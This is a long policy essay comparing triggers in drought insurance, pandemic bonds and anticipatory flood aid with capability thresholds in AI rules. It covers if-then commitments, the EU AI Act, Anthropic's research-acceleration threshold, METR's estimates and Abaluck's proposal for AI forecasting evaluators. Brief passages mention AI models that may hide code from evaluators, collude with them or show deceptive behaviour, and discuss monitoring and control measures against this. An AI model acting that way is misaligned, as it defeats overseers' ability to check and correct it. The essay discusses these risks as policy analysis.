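Malawi paid a $5 million premium to insure against drought in the 2015–16 season, according to ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience*. The drought left 6.7 million people short of food, and the government declared an emergency in April 2016. But the model used to determine payouts produced a low estimate of the number of people affected, so the insurer found that it owed nothing.

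The model wrongly assumed that farmers grew a variety of maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, when many had switched to one that takes 90 days. The timing of the rain suited the slower maize but ruined the faster kind. When African Risk Capacity corrected the assumption, the model triggered a payout. The insurer paid $8.1 million in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared the emergency.

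The people who needed food bore the delay, along with whoever paid for relief in the meantime. The payment came to about $1.20 for each person who needed food, and ActionAid called it "too little, too late". VOA reported that the insurer rejected ActionAid's report and said it had worked with Malawian experts to adapt the model. Under a strict reading of the policy, the insurer might have owed nothing, because the government had accepted the crop assumption when it bought the cover. Malawi was paid only because the insurer agreed to revise the policy after a public outcry.

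African Risk Capacity concluded that the case confirmed its model was sound, because the model gave a reasonable result with the right crop. That is fair for the calculations, but a buyer also needs the assumptions to be right. The gap between what an index shows and what people lose is called basis risk, and the policyholder bears it. A buyer can check for it beforehand by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the payout disappears. GFDRR (2017) ran this kind of test on the model, with maize in Malawi as one example, but only after the dispute.

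Malawi bought drought cover again. In August 2024 it received $11.2 million for a drought that had led it to declare a state of disaster earlier that year, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). This time the index triggered a payout as intended, but the money still arrived after the harvest had failed. African Risk Capacity has since been piloting anticipatory drought insurance in Malawi and Zambia (Poole, in *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*).

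### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank wanted a way to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest in return for the risk of losing some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions on its size, spread and growth. Germany, Japan and Australia gave about $205 million, part of which paid the interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). The interest above the benchmark rate came to about $25 million a year, based on rates reported by Gulf Times.

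The bonds' conditions depended on observed cases. In 2020, the firm that did the calculations at first found that Covid-19 had not met them. The dates after that were:

- **31 March:** the outbreak met every condition. By then the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, which was 0.62 percent of the world total (Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*), so the world had about 750,000.
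- **16 April:** the calculation agent confirmed that a payout was due.
- **27 April:** the facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, or about $3 million each (World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020)).
- **30 September:** the last of the money had reached them (World Bank (2020)).

The poorest countries had reported few cases when the conditions for payment were met, so in that respect the money came early. But the fund was meant to help stop an outbreak from becoming a pandemic, and it paid nothing until the outbreak had become one. The World Bank shelved a second bond sale after this criticism, according to Radio Jamaica News' *World Bank shelves plans for second sale of pandemic bonds*.

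A trigger based on observed events protects investors well against false alarms, and they would want higher interest to accept a looser one. Donors would then pay more in every year without a pandemic. The pandemic bonds made cover cheaper by paying out later, which is a bad trade-off for an infectious disease because it spreads further with each week of delay. An observed trigger does much less harm after a cyclone, when the agency mainly needs to replace what people have lost.

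### Whether acting early helped

The best recent test is *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same cash either within days of a flood or later. Households received $115 in Nepal in 2022 and $41 in Bangladesh in 2024. The later groups waited about six weeks after the flood peak in Nepal and one or two months in Bangladesh.

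Shortly after the flood, households that already had the cash scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of food consumption, though chance could explain the difference. They relied 6.8 percent less on coping measures, such as cutting back on meals, and reported being more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh they had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. These figures compare households that had received cash with households that had not, so they mainly show that cash helps.

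In the later rounds, once the second group had been paid, the two groups did about equally well, even though the second group's money was more recent. Early cash therefore gave the first group a few better weeks without leaving it worse off later. The study found no lasting effect on assets or earnings.

In Nepal, the first payments went out two days after the flood peaked, so this half of the study tests fast aid rather than aid ahead of a flood. Christian and colleagues also note that they did not test targeting errors. Severe floods followed both triggers, so the study can't show what a false alarm costs.

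Larger payments seem to do more. Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end*, a synthesis by two staff at the charity Mercy Corps, describes the Bangladesh and Nepal results as earlier aid rather than different aid. But in Mongolia, $236 and a veterinary kit before an extreme winter helped herders keep animals they would otherwise have lost. In Nigeria, $400 before a flood let families reinforce their homes and protect their belongings. According to the International Rescue Committee, a randomised trial there found that households paid before the flood invested more in productive assets than those paid afterwards. In Somalia, a lump sum before a drought reduced livestock losses, but the same kind of help paid in instalments did not.

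Estimates of the financial return come mostly from organisations that run or promote these schemes. The UN's food and agriculture agency estimated that its work before the 2023–24 El Niño returned from $1.36 per dollar spent in El Salvador to $2.98 in Honduras (Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* (2025)). If those benefits arise only when the bad weather comes, the cost-loss rule favours acting only when its probability is above 74 percent in El Salvador and 34 percent in Honduras, and a few false alarms would cancel the gain in El Salvador.

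It is much harder to establish how often schemes act on forecasts of disasters that never happen. Agencies activated their plans 146 times in 54 countries in 2025, releasing almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). Those totals include activations whether or not the predicted disaster followed. The UN fund's summary of its own 2025 activations describes the hurricane that hit Cuba and Haiti after the fund paid, but gives only the forecasts for droughts in Afghanistan and Guatemala and floods in Nigeria. Nobody can check whether the thresholds are right without a record of what happened after every activation.

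### Who pays for a false alarm

Donor governments pay for most false alarms, through funds such as the UN's. Aid agencies pay for preparations such as registering households and storing supplies, which the UN fund does not cover. The fund's income each year is limited, so money spent on a flood that never comes is not available for other emergencies.

By November 2025, the UN fund had promised $124.7 million to 25 plans, each with roughly a one-in-three to one-in-five chance of being triggered in a year. It should therefore expect to pay out $25 million to $42 million a year, and by mid-November it had paid $38 million in 2025. This lets the fund promise far more than it sets aside. The risk is that one climate event sets off many triggers in the same year. The fund's promises have grown from about $48 million in 2020, while its yearly income has fallen from $624 million to a projected $410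 million. It is looking into insurance against a year with many triggers, for which it would have to pay a premium.

Donors agree to all this beforehand partly so that aid can be released quickly. In October 2025, the fund activated its plan for Cuba within four minutes of the trigger being met, five days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall there. Prior agreement also protects the officials who act. An official who must defend each payment afterwards has good reason to wait until a flood is certain, because people notice money spent on a flood that didn't happen more readily than losses that early aid would have prevented.

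The German Red Cross's *Closing the gap* argues that the benefits of acting early will outweigh the occasional wasted payment over time. That depends on donors funding the scheme for long enough. If an agency acts on four forecasts that each give a 25 percent chance of flooding, there is a 32 percent chance that no flood follows any of them. Donors who judged the scheme on those four alarms would close it, even though its threshold was correct. A fund that covers twenty countries gathers enough forecasts for a fair judgment much sooner than a charity that covers one river.

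## Rules for AI that act on expected capabilities

Rules for AI models use triggers too. A government or company decides in advance that when a model reaches a certain level, its developer must test it more, protect it better or hold it back. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what sets off the duty:

- **Compute.** The duty begins when a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model.
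- **A measured capability.** The duty begins when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
- **An expected capability.** The duty begins when somebody forecasts that a model will soon be able to do it.

Compute is the easiest measure to know in advance, because the developer decides how much to use. A company that books 10,000 chips for a month, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can calculate before it starts that training will pass the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 12 days. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method gets more ability out of the same chips. Tests measure danger more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists.

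Because safeguards take time to build, it matters whether the duty to build them begins with a forecast or a test. Suppose a developer's models will be able to help make a biological weapon in 12 months, and the safeguards take nine months to build. If the duty begins with a forecast made three months from now, the safeguards will be ready when the capability arrives. If it begins with a test, the developer starts work in month 12 and finishes in month 21, and must withhold the model or accept the risk in the meantime. But if the forecast is wrong and the capability is five years away, the developer has paid for safeguards that aren't needed yet and may be out of date by the time they are.

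### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) makes the main case for waiting until tests show a capability. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it, helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if necessary. Karnofsky calls X the tripwire.

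In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model has this ability, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer can't meet both conditions, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice the developer would have to pause development when it saw warning signs.

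The commitment is attractive because people who disagree about the future can all sign it. Someone who expects the capability next year gets safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than the tests. This is also the argument that the commitment is fair, since nobody bears a heavy cost because of somebody else's prediction.

The tests are the difficult part. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to build a real weapon with the model's help. Novices could instead do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, developers mostly asked models questions that were strictly easier than the task they feared. A model that fails the easy questions probably can't do the hard task, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. A model may also do better with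 prompts or tools the testers didn't try, or do well only because it has memorised similar questions.

Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, so that the duty can begin when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly reached it. He also wants companies to forecast when they will reach each tripwire, so that they can hire people and build safeguards in time. Forecasts therefore guide preparation, while the heavy duty depends on test results. Bangladesh's flood scheme similarly uses a weaker forecast for getting ready and a stronger one for spending the money.

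Karnofsky (2024) published a second paper on choosing tripwires that December. By then the idea had wide support. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or below once safeguards were in place.

#### Objections to waiting

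The economist Jason Abaluck argues in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) that the capabilities people test may be poor proxies for danger. A dangerous change could also occur in an ability nobody measures, and the tripwire would then fire too late. A buffer doesn't help with that, because it only moves the threshold for the tested abilities.

The post *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which favours an if-then treaty, discusses another objection, that developers would race to the brink and hope they could stop there. A developer that finds its model has crossed a tripwire has already paid to train it, and its rivals may be a few months behind, so this is the most expensive time to ask it to pause.

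There is some evidence that developers reinterpret their red lines as they reach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that a commitment written in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and that models have since done this or come close. Nobody signed such a commitment in 2020, so Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is firmer evidence. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical account, the company dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that keeping that commitment while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. Karnofsky supported the rewrite, and his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks people to treat such policies as "works in progress rather than sacred cows".

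None of this shows that forecast triggers would work better. A company willing to rewrite a rule about a test result can rewrite a rule about a forecast just as easily, and with less embarrassment, because a forecast is easier to dispute.

### Forecasts in EU and California law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

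Under the EU AI Act, a company that decides on 1 March to carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ending in June, must notify the European Commission by mid-March. If it cancels the run in April, the notification will have wasted only the effort of writing a letter. The Act also lets the developer argue that its model is safe despite its size. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

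The Act relies on a forecast of compute, which is a plan, and the company can choose to stay just under the threshold. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Companies that follow its safety chapter define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards for each. They must also make a harder forecast, estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

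No duty begins when the estimated date arrives, so predicting a capability too early has almost no consequences for a company. The EU's AI Office receives the estimates and could later compare them with events. A company that repeatedly reached capabilities well before its predicted dates would build up a visible record. The code doesn't reward accuracy, so the Office would have to make the comparison itself.

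California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar compute trigger. It covers a developer that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, but they don't have to forecast when that will happen.

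### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy goes further, because an expectation alone can meet its threshold for AI that helps build better AI. If such AI makes progress much faster, people may have too little time to understand each new model before the next one arrives.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress. The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling.

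Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' output. Suppose AI lets each researcher design twice as many experiments, but the company has only enough chips to run 50 percent more. Output per researcher has doubled, but the pace of progress may have risen by 50 percent or less.

#### The August risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject before. Its review of the company's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

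Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, described an updated threshold for automated research. The company still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

In its published report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

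The public sentence was accurate, but 1.97 is much closer to the threshold than "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not.

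#### METR's own estimate

METR also measured for itself how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025.

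| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3) |
| Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old one without AI.

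The threshold of two lies inside most of these ranges, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the evidence as showing that it had. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that repeatedly builds better AI.) Outsiders are worse placed to judge. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue for one jump and otherwise no change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

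METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, and it could publish its main conclusions. Those conclusions are more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but outsiders can't check them.

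#### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, so it also had to describe the risk to investors. It changed the wording twice in about two weeks:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding it.
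- **10 November.** It announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected of future models and how fast its work was moving overall. It did not rely on what current models had shown.

The day before that last filing, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

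There is good reason to let expectations count, because evidence of faster progress comes from finished models. By the time the trend is clear, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration, which supports this. With the measured pace near 1.9 and rising, a company that waited for a figure clearly above two would have waited through some of the period the rule was meant to cover.

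The forecast itself is hard to assess, however, because Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much faster it expected progress to become, or give a date. Without a date, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had given the ranges and assumptions that the EU's code calls for.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese technology news site DoNews, observes that the disclosure supports Anthropic's claim to a technical lead while also warning investors that safety constraints could slow its business. A company selling shares has reason to promote its technical lead, but it also risks lawsuits if it omits a known danger.

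#### What followed from it

Meeting the threshold brought no pause. Zinner lists the measures that Anthropic's policy plans for this stage:

- Keep records of critical development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems.
- Carry out ambitious security research.
- Assess systematically whether models behave as intended, by examining their inner workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
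- Find ways around its own safeguards better than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.
- Report on progress and findings, with outside review.

On 10 November, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. According to 杨, it had also said that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

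The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September Amodei had publicly urged AI companies to slow down. At the time, METR's researchers were inside the company measuring its pace of AI development, which had roughly doubled.

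These duties were light, which probably made it easier for Anthropic to act on an expectation. Under the cost-loss rule for flood aid, small precautions are worth starting at a fairly low probability, but a pause needs a much higher one. If the threshold had required Anthropic to stop training two weeks before it sold its shares, the company would have had far more reason to find the evidence inconclusive. Mowshowitz similarly expects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

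### Abaluck's forecasting models

Anthropic made its own forecast and decided what followed from it. Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 would take both jobs away from the company. Companies don't bear the full cost of a disaster, he reasons, so somebody outside has to decide, and that somebody needs inside information in nearly real time. His solution is to have AI models do the forecasting:

1. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, builds a set of "evaluators", forecasting systems that run on several different AI models.
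2. Every leading AI company gives the evaluators read-only access to its code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator independently forecasts the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carries on as planned.
4. The agency combines the risks into one headline figure by a rule that it fixes in advance.
5. If the figure passes a set level, the company must pause the development of its most advanced models, and people carry out a long audit.
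6. The company may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Under step 6, a company knows from the start what will end the pause. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the forecast for a new model is 3 percent. The company adds stricter screening of biology questions, and the forecast falls to 0.6 percent. If it stays below the limit for, say, 60 days, work resumes. The waiting period also keeps work from stopping and restarting every week when the forecast hovers around 1 percent.

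Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people, anywhere in the world, by June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must have been a substantial cause.

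#### Tests that must come first

Abaluck wants evidence that the evaluators can forecast before anyone relies on them. He sets out three questions:

- Can evaluators with inside information beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and changes in company valuations?
- Can they predict steps on the way to a disaster? One example is how much a model can speed up the training of other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Others are failures of biological security short of a disaster, and success at persuading people to do something costly.
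- On both kinds of question, do they beat prediction markets and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts?

On the public benchmark Abaluck cites, the best models of 2025–26 roughly matched the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters. The gap has since narrowed, and Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison of a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots ended in a statistical tie. Until the models catch up, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with those of superforecasters, who can't update theirs as often.

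These tests use events that happen often enough to check. If evaluators give a 20 percent chance to each of 200 such events and about 40 happen, their probabilities are sound for events of that kind. This result is weaker evidence that their forecasts are sound for a disaster that has never happened. As with the engineer's dam, a disaster with a 1 percent chance each year may not happen for decades, leaving nothing to check the forecast against.

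The trigger makes the forecast even harder to check, as happens with any forecast that people act on. If a high forecast leads OpenAI to add the safeguards in the GPT-7 example, the forecast's condition is never met, so nobody can score the forecast.

#### Hiding information and setting the level

Companies could respond by becoming more careful, which is what Abaluck wants, or by hiding information. He proposes fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal liability for deliberate concealment, with regular audits of what the evaluators see. Ofgem faced a milder version of this problem because its estimates of what network companies needed depended partly on what the companies told it.

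An AI model might also hide its code from the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck would use evaluators from several sources, keep the companies from knowing which ones, and raise an alarm at any communication between the evaluators and the models they watch. He doubts that anyone can prevent evasion by models entirely, and wants the forecasts to account for it. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities and explanations. Only regulators could read the explanations, much as the public cannot see what is redacted in METR's evidence.

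The proposal leaves open two choices that would decide many cases. The first is how to combine evaluators' estimates when they disagree. If four evaluators put a risk at 0.5 percent and a fifth puts it at 6 percent, the average is 1.6 percent and the median is 0.5 percent, so a 1 percent limit would stop the company only if the average is used. The second is how to combine different risks. Abaluck suggests taking the largest, for example. If three independent risks are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 percent, the largest is under 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 2.4 percent.

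He also leaves the limit itself for separate analysis. He is sure only about extremes, such as a 10 percent risk of human extinction within a year, which would call for immediate action. He wants to set "speed limits" for development instead of banning it, an idea he credits to Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), and he thinks they should be set in terms of conditional forecasts. A limit on compute would hold every company to the same amount of training regardless of its safeguards, while a limit on forecast risk would let companies with better safeguards move faster. Anthropic's threshold also measures the pace of progress, but it sets no maximum.

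## Who would pay if forecasts of AI capability were wrong

A rule based on expected capabilities depends on a forecast. If the forecast is too high, a developer holds back a harmless model, and if it is too low, people face a danger that nobody has prepared for. Forecasters of AI progress have made both mistakes in recent years, but they have more often guessed too low.

### The record so far

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity for the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirty-eight of those questions have since resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved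 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram or less in 2024. It cost $7.50.

Forecasts for a single year did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results:

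| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
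| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters had worked in AI or studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were more willing than most people to forecast fast progress, yet they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Their record shows that someone could have forecast the test scores well, but a regulator choosing a panel in 2024 might not have chosen them.

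More conventional panels underestimated how fast AI would progress. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel expected AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. The following spring, the experts forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. Before that survey closed, METR had already measured a figure of 3.1 hours (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

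Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters' predictions were furthest below the outcomes, AI experts' were closer, and company leaders' were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but the score had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

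AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters put the chance of this happening within the year at 5 percent.

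Errors in older forecasts look more balanced. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey of 352 AI scientists, conducted six years before ChatGPT, and found their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall. An analysis of a later forecasting tournament for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in compute and research output.

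#### A group that graded itself

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published its mistakes in more detail than most. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might overtake people during 2027. They thought that was the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group calculated that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

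The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025. In April 2026 it moved them earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little and felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

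Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which their boldest model had given less than a 4 percent chance.

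Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice. But a law that tied duties to this group's central date would have postponed those duties in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. A developer can't build safeguards to a deadline that moves by a year or more at a time.

### From test scores to harm

Rules about dangerous AI depend on what a test score means for someone trying to do harm, and in biology a model's score can differ greatly from the help it gives that person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that a panel of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters mostly thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025.

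A second panel forecast the results of a laboratory trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out three basic tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use AI models from the summer of 2025, and the other half had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. Virologists were furthest off, with a forecast of 40 percent.

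Those percentages amount to about four and five people, respectively, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, forecasters expected the written test result at least five years too late, and their forecasts for the laboratory work were about five times too high. A trigger based on the written test would have been met in the spring of 2025, when the models' practical help to novices was too small for this trial to detect.

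#### Rare harms seldom settle an argument

Forecasters can build a track record on benchmarks, because new scores arrive every few months, but not on engineered epidemics, which, like dam failures, may not happen for decades. Until one happens, people who dismissed the risk have the better record, as Sempere pointed out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023).

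The 2022 tournament had the same problem. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. The people with the best short-term scores also didn't agree on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term scores and long-term risk forecasts.

The median expert on the first biology panel put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97 percent under the lower figure and 86 percent under the higher one. Waiting ten years without seeing one would therefore do little to show which figure was right, although the higher is five times the lower.

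Forecasts that are accurate on average can also be wrong where errors matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts. They matched events well overall but were biased in one direction in some highly consequential areas.

### Who loses from an early trigger, and from a late one

When a trigger fires too early, the developer loses sales while its bills continue, and its investors lose part of what they paid for. Anthropic's scheduled compute payments from late 2027 average about $117 billion a year, or $29 billion over a three-month pause, although existing customers would still use much of that capacity. Users lose whatever the new model would have done for them, and nobody records that loss. When a trigger fires too late, the loss falls mostly on people who never bought the product.

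The cost-loss rule for flood aid shows why these groups want different thresholds. In an invented example, a three-month delay costs a developer and its investors $2 billion and users $1 billion. If a disaster is coming, the delay gives time for safeguards that would prevent $300 billion of harm, $20 billion of it to the developer.

| Who decides | Cost of delay | Loss avoided | Delay if the chance is above |
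|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and investors | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% |
| Everyone else | $1 billion | $280 billion | 0.36% |
| All of them together | $3 billion | $300 billion | 1% |

If the chance is 3 percent, the developer prefers to release the model, although waiting would be better for everyone taken together. If it is 0.5 percent, the public prefers a delay that costs twice what it is worth, so neither side should set the threshold alone. If the developer also makes the forecast, it can get under a 1 percent threshold by reporting 0.9 percent when it believes the chance is 3 percent, and later events are unlikely to show that it lied.

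If $1.5 billion of the developer's lost sales go to a rival, society doesn't lose that money, and the joint threshold falls to 0.5 percent. But if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay prevents little harm and may not be worthwhile at any probability.

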